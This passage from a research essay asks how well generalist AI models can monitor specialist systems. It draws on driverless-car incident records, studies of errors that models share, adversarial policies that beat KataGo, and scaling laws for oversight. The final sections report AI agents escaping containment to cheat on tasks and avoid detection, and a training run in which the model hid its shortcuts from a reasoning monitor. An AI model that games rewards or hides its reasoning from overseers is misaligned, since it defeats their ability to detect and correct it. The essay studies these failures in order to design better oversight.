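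*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary record from the National Transportation Safety Board, describes an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026. A driverless car stopped for a school bus and sent a query to a remote human assistant in Michigan about whether this was "a school bus with active signals". The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally. The car was already in a safe state before the assistant's answer led it to leave that state, although calling a person is often the recommended response to an alarm.

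It is hard to know how common such errors are. US Senator Markey (2026) investigated the industry and found that companies differed in the location and qualifications of their remote assistants. He accused the companies of avoiding full transparency about what the assistants do. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that in November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether the school-bus fix had worked, because most of the violations came after it.

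On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40-mile-an-hour limit. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) states that the car detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and drove on. This response was too weak, but an alarm that only reported water on the road would have added nothing, because the car had already detected it. As an interim remedy, Waymo kept its cars away from fast roads when and where flooding was likely.

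The causes of the freeway incidents are less clear. On 19 April 2026, five cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into active construction lanes. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the Phoenix cars did not recognise the signs. The Bay Area cars failed to recognise the construction zone, wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards, or both. A general model that can interpret a row of cones might have helped if the cars failed to recognise the zone. If they recognised it but gave it too little weight, the monitor would have had to evaluate the car's decision as well as interpret the scene.

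Waymo updated all its driverless cars by the end of June, but closed-lane incidents recurred. Rivers counts eight between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned the cars from the state's freeways starting 11 November.

Because cars in a fleet run the same software, several can make the same mistake on the same day. A general model that took a minute to recognise a closed lane would be too slow to help the first car but might still warn the ones behind it. The recall report doesn't give the intervals between the seven incidents on 18 May, so it doesn't show how many such a warning could have prevented.

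The recall over police hand signals followed a collision in which the car lost track of an officer. According to Claims Journal, the car followed the officer's directions before something temporarily hid the officer from view. The car had apparently interpreted the signals correctly. A monitor that judged each image separately would also lose track of the officer, so it would need a record of the previous few seconds.

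Fire scenes come closest to Waymo's example of the burning vehicle, but the evidence about them is the least detailed. In a letter to developers of driverless cars on 8 July 2026, NHTSA (2026) described a pattern of cars entering emergency scenes or failing to respond to flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones, and wrote that such scenes are not rare "edge cases". The agency did not name any company or say how many incidents had occurred. Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) identified Waymo as the main target and noted that NHTSA had not opened a formal investigation into the problem.

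Press reports describe individual cases but usually don't give the cause. KABC's *Waymo car drives into active fire scene in Hollywood* (2025) describes a car that drove past road flares into a closed street and, according to witnesses, stayed there for about ten minutes. It isn't known whether the VLM recognised the fire, or whether the driving system failed to act on a correct hint. In a similar case in San Antonio, the software may not have been at fault. Nicol's *Driverless Vehicle Enters Incident Scene in San Antonio* (2026) reports that a person was at the wheel and that Waymo blamed human error.

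In the school-bus, flood and hand-signal cases, the cars recognised the important object but then did the wrong thing. These cases favour monitors that compare the scene with the car's action, such as Adejumo and colleagues' monitor, over those that only look for strange scenes. The evidence is limited, though, because the explanations come largely from Waymo, and a handful of recalls may not represent the cars' failures overall.

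### The missing error rates for driverless cars

Waymo has not published a detection rate or false-alarm rate for its VLM's hints, its validation layer or its Critic. Incident records can't be used to estimate these rates, because they cover only failures that nothing prevented. If the validation layer had stopped a thousand cars from passing school buses, those cases would not appear in a vehicle recall report. The public records would therefore look the same whether the layer's detection rate was high or close to zero.

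The records give a rough idea of how rare the failures are. The 12 school-bus citations fell within about seven weeks, when the fleet was driving roughly two million miles a week, according to NHTSA. That is about one citation for every 1.2 million miles, although some illegal passes surely did not lead to citations. A monitor that raised one false alarm every 1,000 miles would produce about 1,200 false alarms for each citation.

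Overall safety figures don't isolate the effect of the monitors either. Waymo reports that its cars have less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers. Even if that figure is right, it reflects the sensors, maps, driving network and checks together. To find out what a monitor contributes, the company could run it on the cars without letting it intervene, record every alarm, and have people who don't know about the alarms judge a sample of the driving. Waymo's Critic already examines millions of road miles a week, so the company probably has much of the data needed for such a study.

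## Measurements of mistakes that models share

Recording a monitor's alarms on the road would show how many of the car's failures the monitor misses, but not whether it misses them for the same reasons the car failed. Most measurements of shared errors come from a simpler setting, where several programs or models of the same kind do the same task.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

In the 1980s, engineers hoped to make software safer by running several independently written versions of a program and taking a majority vote. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether such versions fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simplified anti-missile system, which reads radar points and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students were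 told not to discuss the project with each other. To enter the experiment, each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. The sets differed so that the screening would not filter out common mistakes. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a well-tested reference program.

Six programs never failed, and the average program failed about 700 times in a million. Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. The researchers' test statistic implies that this would have happened on about 126 inputs if the programs had failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

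Some of the shared mistakes came from gaps in the students' mathematics. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at a computer's limited precision. More than one student tested whether three points lie on a line by looking for an angle of zero and forgot that 180 degrees also counts. All the shared faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed occurred at both universities, so a common teacher can't explain them.

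Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of the method, and three of his former students blamed the result on casual programming, inadequate testing and the small size of the programming problem. Their own study of six programs found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, and that the rival study had not tested whether failures coincided. A NASA-led study of 20 programs, which one of the critics had worked on, did test this and also rejected the assumption that the programs failed independently. The reply is convincing on that point, although both sides had only small programs written by students.

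Voting still greatly reduced failures. The reply gives an average failure rate of about 40 in a million for a vote among three of the programs, compared with 700 in a million for one program. But the individual failure rates imply that the vote would have failed only about once in a million if the programs had failed independently. A designer who assumed independence would have underestimated the remaining risk by a factor of more than thirty.

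In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. Two or more of the 48 accepted programs failed together on 429 inputs in a million, compared with 115 expected. The most common mistake was to compute the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. Agents from several companies made this mistake, in all three programming languages tested. Majority voting among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, but most of this gain came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times. Without that program, the average for single programs would have been 173.

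Voting among programs works somewhat better when they come from different models. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) gave twelve language models 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs from different models raised the success rate from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have produced. When all the programs came from one model, voting achieved less than 30% of that gain.

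### Language models that answer the same questions

Accurate models agree often simply because both are right, so a measure of shared error has to allow for accuracy. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed one called CAPA, which counts only agreement beyond chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

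Suppose two models are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions. If their errors were independent, both would be right on 81% and both wrong on 1%, so they would agree on 82% by chance. If they agree on 91%, κ is 0.5, compared with 0 for models whose errors are independent. On multiple-choice questions, CAPA counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. It also uses the probability each model gives to every option, so it treats a model that gives an answer 51% probability as nearly the same as one that gives it 49%.

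Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. More accurate models had higher κ. Question difficulty explained little of this trend.

Better models can have a higher κ without sharing more mistakes in total, because they make fewer mistakes. But a higher κ means that a second model adds less than its accuracy suggests. If two models are right on 60% of yes-or-no questions and their errors are independent, each catches 60% of the other's mistakes. The two 90%-accurate models in the example above catch only 45% of each other's mistakes.

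Similar models also grade each other more generously. When the largest Qwen2.5 model judged free-text answers, it marked 71% of a much smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, even though the small Qwen model scored only 41% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and the Llama model scored 51%.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used a simpler measure, counting how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another, the figures were 42% and 13%. On the larger leaderboard, sharing a developer was associated with about 7 percentage points more agreement, and sharing a base architecture with about 8. Pairs of more accurate models also agreed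 more, even when they shared neither.

Part of this overlap may occur because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. The measure is also uninformative for yes-or-no questions, because two models that are both wrong always give the same answer. Monitors mostly answer yes-or-no questions, so the important figure for them is how often the monitor and the system it checks are wrong on the same question.

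### Two models that accept the same falsehood

Gorbett and colleagues measured shared mistakes among 15 open models with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. The models judged true and false claims from five datasets. The researchers define *false agreement* as the share of false claims that both models in a pair accept.

The researchers obtained each model's verdict in two ways, from the probability that the model gave to the answer "yes" and from a *probe*, a simple formula fitted to the model's internal activations. The models said "yes" too readily, so pairs of them accepted 30% of false claims together. After the researchers adjusted the thresholds so that outputs and probes accepted the same share of all claims, pairs accepted 13.3% of false claims together when judged by outputs and 9.1% when judged by probes. The probes did better because they were more accurate, even though their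 errors were at least as strongly correlated (0.28, compared with 0.25 for outputs).

An overseer might hope to avoid shared errors by pairing models from different families, such as Llama and Qwen. The table shows the results of this pairing for two ways of fitting the probes.

| | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Error correlation, mass-mean probes | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| False agreement, mass-mean probes | 9.8% | 8.9% |
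| Error correlation, logistic probes | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| False agreement, logistic probes | 8.4% | 8.9% |

The correlation fell with both kinds of probe, but false agreement hardly changed. The overlap formula from the theory section explains why. The average probe wrongly accepts about a fifth of false claims, so two probes would often accept the same false claim even if their errors were independent. Such chance overlap accounts for about half of false agreement. The lower correlation affects only the other half, and Gorbett and colleagues estimate that it reduces false agreement by about one percentage point.

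Two of the five families contained only one model each, and these were less accurate than average, which made the mixed pairs look worse. Without those two models, mixing families still reduced false agreement by less than one point. False agreement in individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so an overseer would learn much more by testing a particular pair than by checking who built the models. On average, disagreement between two probes exposed only about 40% of the more accurate probe's mistakes.

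### A check that needs no labels

Measuring false agreement normally requires knowing which claims are false. Gorbett and colleagues measure part of it without that knowledge. They pair each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72", and ask each model about the two separately. Exactly one claim in each pair is true, so if two models both accept both claims, they must have made the same mistake. The share of pairs on which this happens is the *consistency floor*, and false agreement must be at least this high.

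Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs. Both accept the false claim in 10 pairs, and in 6 of those they also both accept the true claim. The floor is then 6% and false agreement is 10%. In the other 4 pairs, at least one model may have accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, which is wrong but consistent, so it looks the same as a correct answer.

Collecting more unlabelled answers doesn't improve the lower limit. If both models accept claim A and reject its opposite, they give the same answers whether A is true or false. The paper proves that no better lower limit is possible without labels or further assumptions.

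With the bias towards "yes" removed, the floor revealed 30% to 78% of the shared errors in the models' outputs, depending on the dataset. The range was 5% to 77% for probes trained on both claims of each pair, because such probes rarely contradict themselves. The check is therefore weakest for consistent models, which an overseer would most want to use.

An operator could apply the same idea to the truck by asking the monitor to judge two claims, "the car must obey these traffic lights" and "the car may ignore these traffic lights". If the monitor accepted both, the operator would know that one answer was wrong. But a monitor that consistently mistook the cargo for working signals would accept only the first claim and pass. Measuring errors that the monitor shares with the specialist is harder, because the specialist would also have to judge both claims, and a network that outputs steering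 angles can't.

The researchers also tried to find the shared errors among claims that both models had accepted. A classifier trained on labelled examples of shared errors had an AUROC of 0.82 on the dataset it was trained on, but only about 0.65 on new datasets. Probes trained only to distinguish true claims from false ones did better than the classifier on familiar data, with an AUROC of 0.90.

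These results come from open models tested on fixed claims with step-by-step reasoning switched off. Errors may be more correlated when one model checks text that another has written.

### Forecasts with highly correlated errors

Spiro (2026) found a much higher correlation in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, which tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on forecasts of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average pairwise correlation of 0.77. Leaving out questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training barely changed the correlation.

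Spiro concludes that the three models act almost like a single forecaster, but the error correlation of 0.77 overstates their similarity. The error is the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Two forecasters who gave every event a 40% chance would therefore have perfectly correlated errors, even if their reasons were unrelated. Both would be 60 points too low whenever an event happened and 40 points too high whenever it didn't. This makes the 0.77 not comparable with the correlations of 0.25 to 0.42 that Gorbett and colleagues found, which cover only yes-or-no errors on false claims.

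### How far this applies to a generalist and a specialist

All of these studies pair systems of the same kind. A specialist and a generalist differ in their training data, their goals and often their inputs, which should make their errors less alike.

The best evidence on shared mistakes comes from image classifiers. Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk compared 82 models in *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (2021) and counted the images that only one model of a pair got right. The more the two models' training methods differed, the higher this number was. It was lowest when the models differed only in their random starting values, higher when they had different architectures, and highest when they had learned from different datasets.

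One of the pairs tested resembles a specialist and a generalist. EfficientNet-B3, trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs, classified 80.9% of ImageNet's test images correctly. ALIGN, trained on a broad collection of images and text but not on ImageNet, classified 75.5% correctly. Combined, they reached 84.9%, so the weaker model must have supplied useful information that the stronger one lacked. In a similar pair, each model tended to be more confident on the images that it alone got right, which helped the combination favour the correct answer. The broad model was better on human-made objects, and the ImageNet model was better on nature.

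A small comparison of a narrow AI system with people gives a similar result. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* compares language models trained for one kind of judgement with the majority vote of human experts on 89 management pitches (*LLMs learn scientific taste*, 2026). The models were wrong on 33 pitches and the expert majority on 52. Both were wrong on 20, close to the roughly 19 expected if their errors were independent. With only 89 cases, the comparison could easily have missed a moderate correlation. It also used people, rather than an AI model, as the judges with broad knowledge.

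Searches of the machine-learning, medical and robotics literature turned up no study that directly measured how the errors of a specialist and a generalist monitor overlap. *Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs?* (2025) compares the accuracy of the two kinds of model, but accuracy alone doesn't show whether they misread the same scans. A monitor's recall on the specialist's real failures is a closer measure of overlap, because both systems have failed in every case the monitor misses. But recall alone can't show whether the monitor missed a case because it is weak in general or because something misled both systems. The difference matters because a stronger monitor would help with general weakness but might repeat a mistake that has a common cause. Such common causes can arise in at least three ways.

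### The same camera or scene description

A monitor that uses the same camera as the specialist can't detect a pedestrian hidden by dirt on the lens, however much general knowledge it has. If the image lacks the necessary information in 30% of the specialist's failures, a monitor limited to that image can catch those failures only by luck or by noticing that the image is poor, so its recall can hardly exceed 70%.

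A text description can cause the same problem. In Elhafsi and colleagues' experiment, the object detector labelled a real stop sign as a picture on a billboard. If the car relied on the same detector, it would act on the same wrong label that its monitor received.

Models that share an input don't always make the same errors, though. The image classifiers were all given the same photographs and still made different mistakes. The risk of shared errors is highest when information in the input is missing or wrong. In those cases, a second sensor would probably help more than a second model.

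### The same pretrained base

*If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (2026) notes that robot policies built on VLMs inherit the underlying model's understanding of scenes and instructions. They can also inherit its mistakes. In one pair of models that Kim and colleagues compared, a Llama model that accepts images and a related text-only Llama model chose the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions that both got wrong. A shared base may also be hard to detect from outside. A Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on more than 99.8% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them.

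This is consistent with the finding that mixing model families hardly reduces false agreement. Two models from one family may come from separate training runs, but a robot policy and a monitor built on the same VLM start from identical weights.

In Kachaev and colleagues' tests, OpenVLA had lost traffic knowledge after its underlying VLM was trained further on robot data. That VLM could act as OpenVLA's monitor and restore some of this knowledge. But the VLM itself got 24% of the traffic questions wrong, and OpenVLA could have inherited those errors. A monitor with the same base is therefore better suited to restoring lost knowledge than to supplying knowledge that the base never had. Waymo's Driver and Critic raise the same concern about inherited errors, since both come from one foundation model.

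### The same human labels or habits

Two systems can also learn the same mistake from labels written by people. If the labels in a driving dataset don't distinguish working traffic lights from lights that a driver should ignore, any specialist or monitor trained on them may mistake traffic lights being carried as cargo for working signals.

Gorbett and colleagues tested one small part of this by fitting the two probes in each pair to different halves of the labelled claims. The error correlation fell by only 0.043 with logistic probes and not at all with mass-mean probes, so sharing examples had little effect on it. But both halves came from the same datasets, so any systematic habit of the labellers would still have affected both probes.

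Training for the same task may matter more. Goel and colleagues paired small language models with larger ones, both trained for the same tasks. Averaged over 15 tasks, the small models were wrong on about 21% of cases and the large ones on about 14%. Their figures imply that both were wrong on about 11%, whereas independent errors would give about 3%. Some of this gap arises because certain tasks are harder for every model. Still, the gap suggests that a monitor trained further on the specialist's task could lose much of its independence.

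Systems that share no labels may still pick up common human habits from the web. Spiro compared the average bias of language-model forecasts in five subject areas with the bias of human forecasts made before ChatGPT's release. The correlation was 0.87, which suggests that the models had absorbed existing human biases. But with only five points, the result was not quite statistically significant, and the correlation disappeared when the models were compared with later human forecasts. The 1986 programmers are better evidence that human habits can cause shared errors. One of them had more than ten years of professional experience, but that person's program failed on the same inputs as one written by a student with no professional experience.

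Shared labels can also distort the measurement. If a label is wrong and both systems are right, a tester records a shared error that never happened. If both systems have learned the wrong label, the tester records two correct answers and misses the error they share.

### An experiment that would measure the overlap

Researchers could start with recordings of a specialist's real failures and match each with several successes under similar conditions, such as the same task and lighting. For each case, a generalist would answer the specialist's question, such as whether a scan shows a bleed, and separately decide whether to raise an alarm, all without seeing the specialist's verdict. The correct answers should come from a source that neither system learned from, such as a follow-up scan or a force sensor in the robot's hand.

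If the generalist monitor were wrong on 20% of the expert system's successes and 60% of the matched failures, the two systems would clearly tend to err on the same cases. To find out why, the researchers could change one possible cause at a time. They could give the monitor its own camera or a scene description checked by a person, or train versions of it on labels from different groups of people.

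The effect of a shared base needs two specialists and two monitors, because one base model may simply be better than the other. Suppose the researchers build one specialist and one monitor on base A and another of each on base B, and find these hypothetical recall rates:

| | Failures of specialist A caught | Failures of specialist B caught |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor A | 60% | 75% |
| Monitor B | 80% | 65% |

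Each monitor scores 15 points lower when it monitors the specialist built on the same base model. Neither a generally better monitor nor a specialist with more obvious failures could produce this pattern.

The researchers would need around 400 failures from each specialist to measure a monitor's recall to within about five percentage points. A robot that fails in 30% of trials would produce that many in about 1,300 trials. A scan reader that is wrong in 1% of cases would need 40,000 scans, far fewer than the 332,809 in the largest hospital study. A driverless car that fails once in a million miles would need to drive 400 million miles.

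*The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, by Butler and Finelli, argues that experiments can't establish that separate versions of extremely reliable software fail independently. Researchers could instead test an earlier, less reliable version of the car, but the failures that developers have since fixed may not resemble the ones that remain.

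## Experiments with large skill gaps, and what follows for AI control

Research on AI control has to allow for systems that work against their overseers. The tests so far have covered only failures that happened by accident, such as the Tesla fooled by a truck carrying traffic lights, and scenes that imitated such failures.

Average error rates are much less informative when failures are deliberate. For example, Adejumo and colleagues' driving monitor was usually right but did badly on scenes with a mural. This weakness hardly matters if murals rarely cause accidents. But someone who knew about it and wanted to cause harm would choose such scenes every time, making the monitor's recall on ordinary failures irrelevant.

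The opponent could be the specialist itself, if training gave it aims that its developers didn't intend. It could also be a developer who trains the specialist to get past the monitor, or a user who steers it into situations that the monitor misjudges. In September 2026 Yoshua Bengio wrote about recent incidents in which AI agents escaped their containment to cheat on tasks and tried to avoid detection (Bengio, *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*). Those agents plan and act over many steps. If the specialist is a network that only steers a car or reads scans, the opponent is more likely to be a person.

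### How a superhuman Go program lost to a bad player

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones, and a player captures a group of connected stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, is much stronger than the best human players. It learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then explores possible continuations.

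Wang, Gleave and colleagues (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2023) trained a program solely to beat KataGo. This attacker played against fixed copies of KataGo and learned from its own moves. It could check how KataGo's network would respond in any position but had no access to the network's weights. Its training used about 14% as much computation as KataGo's.

The attacker won 97% of 1,000 games against KataGo when KataGo searched enough to be far stronger than any human. Even when KataGo searched ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a powerful home computer, the attacker won 72% of 50 games. Yet the attacker plays Go badly enough that amateurs beat it.

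The adversary wins by getting KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then capturing the whole ring. KataGo's network misjudges whether a ring-shaped group is safe. In a typical loss, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture.

A Go expert on the team studied the attacker's games and learned to use the strategy without a computer's help. The expert won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. The expert won even after giving KataGo nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone.

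### Defences that did not last

From December 2022, KataGo's developer started a small share of its practice games from positions with such rings. The updated program soon beat the original attacker almost every time. For *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues then trained new attackers against later versions. They also built their own defended version over nine rounds. In each round, they trained KataGo against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo.

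| Defended version | Positions searched per move | Games lost to a new attacker |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| The same version, against a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |

More search makes KataGo harder to beat, so the drop from 65% to 56% doesn't show that the defence itself improved. The last attacker in the table needed less than 5% of the computation that went into the version it beat.

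All four attackers still used rings, but they varied the ring's size and the stones inside it. Tseng and colleagues report that these variations make little difference to a human defender. KataGo seems to have learned particular examples instead of the general idea. Adejumo and colleagues' driving monitor similarly improved on familiar kinds of scene and got worse on new ones. A Go program that used a vision transformer, a different type of network, had the same weakness as KataGo. Tseng and colleagues therefore suspect the cause is self-play, in which the program only faces an opponent with its own blind spots.

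### Would a generalist have noticed the ring?

Broad knowledge without any Go skill would probably not have revealed this flaw, because it appears only in play on the board. People with both general knowledge and Go skill missed it too. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness until a search aimed specifically at KataGo found it.

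Once someone has pointed out the flaw, though, a player needs little Go skill to defend against the ring. Tseng and colleagues say novices can easily learn to do it. A general model that had learned the rules could count the empty points around a ring and warn when few were left. Its training data might also include online descriptions of the flaw, but that would help only with flaws already published. Neither team tested a general model as a monitor of KataGo.

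The monitor would also have to trust its own count over a superhuman program's 99% win estimate. People find this difficult. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) had people check GPT-4's answers after telling them that the model was usually but not always right. In one study, participants researched the answers online and became more confident in them, even in the wrong ones. In the other, reading arguments for both possible answers helped people when the model was wrong, but not overall.

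Deferring to the specialist makes sense when its failures are random, because it is usually right, but is dangerous when an opponent has chosen a situation because the specialist gets it wrong. A monitor that used KataGo's confidence as evidence would raise an alarm when that confidence collapsed, and by then the ring of stones was usually lost.

### Oversight success as a function of the skill gap

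The Go experiments show that a weak player can beat a much stronger one, but not how well a weaker model can oversee a stronger one in general. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure this with *Elo ratings*, a system from chess that predicts results from the difference between two players' scores. If the overseer has rating E_G and its opponent has rating E_H, the overseer's chance of winning is

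p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

Equal ratings give each side a 50% chance of winning. An overseer rated 200 points below its opponent should win 24% of the time, and one rated 400 points below should win 9%.

Engels and colleagues gave each language model a general rating and separate ratings for each side of each game. The general rating came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. The game ratings came from contests between the models. They expected skill at a game to stay flat until a model is capable enough to play at all, then rise steadily with general ability, and level off once the model plays perfectly. They saw this pattern in a simple counting game and then fitted lines to the results of four oversight games.

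They used these lines to estimate how well oversight would work if the final opponent's general rating was 400 points above that of the first overseer:

| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is defending the right answer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Find a fault that another model has hidden in a program | 10.0% |
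| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI from escaping in a role-played scenario | 9.4% |

Debate has by far the highest result, but a judge who guessed would be right 50% of the time. In the other games, a random player would almost never win, so even 10% reflects some skill.

The estimates also allow for *nested* oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which oversees a stronger one still. Every step must succeed, so the probabilities multiply. Suppose a gap of 400 general points is also a gap of 400 points in the game. One step then succeeds 9% of the time, and two steps of 200 points succeed 6% of the time (24% of 24%). If the game instead favours overseers enough that the first overseer and the final opponent are evenly matched, one step succeeds 50% of the time and two steps 58%. Engels and colleagues chose the best number of steps for each game, so the figures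 in the table are optimistic in this respect.

In other respects the experiments may be too pessimistic or wrong. The models were only role-playing deception and escape because a prompt told them to, which is very different from really escaping. The models are also several generations old.

### Why one skill score fits this arrangement badly

A single general rating can't describe a generalist watching a specialist. KataGo and a model that reads brain scans have no Chatbot Arena rating because they can't hold a conversation, and any rating they were given would be far below the generalist's. Engels and colleagues assume that the monitored system has the higher general rating, because oversight would otherwise be unnecessary, but this assumption fails for specialists. A specialist can have a lower general rating and still be hard to oversee, because it is better at the one task that matters.

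Elo ratings also rank all players on a single scale, so if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A should usually beat C. The Go results break this rule. A 97% win rate against KataGo would put the attacker about 600 points above it, and KataGo is far above every human, but human amateurs beat the attacker.

At least three abilities matter: the specialist's skill at its task, the monitor's skill at the same task, and the monitor's knowledge of things beyond the task. The game ratings could still be useful, because they don't depend on the general rating. Researchers could train several specialists to cause some harmless stand-in for damage, run contests between them and several monitors, and calculate ratings from the results. They could then test whether a monitor gains more from broader knowledge or from a little more skill at the task.

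### Why a narrow system may be easier to control

A narrow system may have no information that a monitor exists. For example, a network may be trained to turn camera images into steering angles, and nothing in that task requires it to learn about monitors. By contrast, OpenAI has published examples in which a general model, told not to use code for a calculation, reasons about whether anyone would notice if it did. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) therefore lists narrow knowledge among the ways to make an AI system less dangerous, along with limiting what it can do and how far ahead it can plan.

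This argument is weaker for robot policies built on vision-language models, which start out with much of the general model's knowledge. It also doesn't apply if the opponent is a person. The Go attacker didn't need any knowledge of what KataGo was, because the researchers' training procedure found KataGo's weakness.

A specialist's actions are also few and often easy to check. This helps when a single action is visibly dangerous, but much less when the harm comes from a long sequence of moves that each look normal. A car can steer, brake and accelerate, and a simple program can block any command that would break a speed limit. But Go also has few possible actions, at most 361 points on which to place a stone. Tseng and colleagues chose it partly because this should have made it one of the easiest places to build a robust system.

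The best argument for a generalist monitor is that serious harm often appears outside the specialist's task. For example, a program that balances a power grid might meet its targets by cutting off a hospital. A generalist couldn't compute a better schedule, but its general knowledge would include the fact that hospitals need electricity. In Go, the only harm is losing the game, so the Go results are a poor guide to this kind of failure.

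A generalist monitor's advantage in knowledge may also last longer than an overseer's does in other forms of oversight. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with a language model did better on difficult questions than either alone. On factual questions, people who had longer conversations with the model were less likely to be right. The researchers suggest that people may have answered when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they didn't. This strategy works only while people know things the model doesn't, which becomes rarer as models improve. A specialist that stays narrow doesn't catch up with its monitor in this way, and newer generalists know more.

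### Where the generalist's advantage runs out

A monitor that is less skilled at the task than the specialist can't easily distinguish a harmful action from an expert one, because both may look strange to it. If it flags an action whenever it can't follow the specialist's reasoning, it will flag much of the work that makes the specialist valuable, but if it ignores these cases, harmful actions can pass as expertise.

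*Backdoor Code* offers some reassurance. More capable models were better at producing working hidden faults, but those faults were no more likely to escape the overseer's notice. However, Engels and colleagues point out that these faults were simple and often obvious to people, so the finding may not hold for an expert system in a field the monitor barely understands.

Most narrow systems also don't write down their reasoning, so their monitors lack the most useful evidence available to monitors of general models. In *CoT Monitoring*, OpenAI researchers had GPT-4o look for cheating by a stronger model, o3-mini, on programming tasks. GPT-4o did this effectively by reading o3-mini's written reasoning, which can reveal far more than its actions and outputs alone. A detector can read a narrow system's internal activations instead, but general knowledge contributes little to that.

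The generalist may also be less trustworthy than the narrow system. The agents in the incidents that Bengio describes are much more like a general model than like a scan reader. Giving a general model control over a safe, narrow machine could therefore increase the risk. If the generalist can only trigger an existing fallback, it can do less damage, though it could still cause trouble by staying silent or raising needless alarms.

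### Training a specialist on the monitor's verdicts

Developers will be tempted to use a good monitor's alarms to train the specialist, as Waymo does with its Critic. This can make the specialist safer but the monitor less useful. Suppose a specialist has 100 failures and the monitor catches 80 of them. Suppose also that training on the alarms removes nine-tenths of the failures the monitor catches but none of the others. The specialist then has 28 failures, and the monitor catches only 8 of them, so its recall falls from 80% to 29%.

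In this example nobody is trying to deceive the monitor, and the failures it misses don't increase. They can increase if bad behaviour earns a reward and only the monitor's penalty discourages it. The specialist can then score well either by behaving properly or by misbehaving in ways the monitor doesn't detect, and training reinforces both.

Google reported an example of this in October 2026. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details, which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The run was small and not part of any released model. During training, words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of cheating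 in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the signs in the solutions are a fair measure of cheating, unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled. A monitor that only counted suspicious words would have reported a large improvement. In a similar run without the penalty on reasoning, the model kept mentioning cheating about as often, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

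This was a single small run with a general model, and a narrow controller has no written reasoning to censor. But the same thing could happen with any signal a monitor relies on. For instance, if developers penalised a robot policy whenever a detector found suspicious activations, training could change the activations without changing what the robot does.

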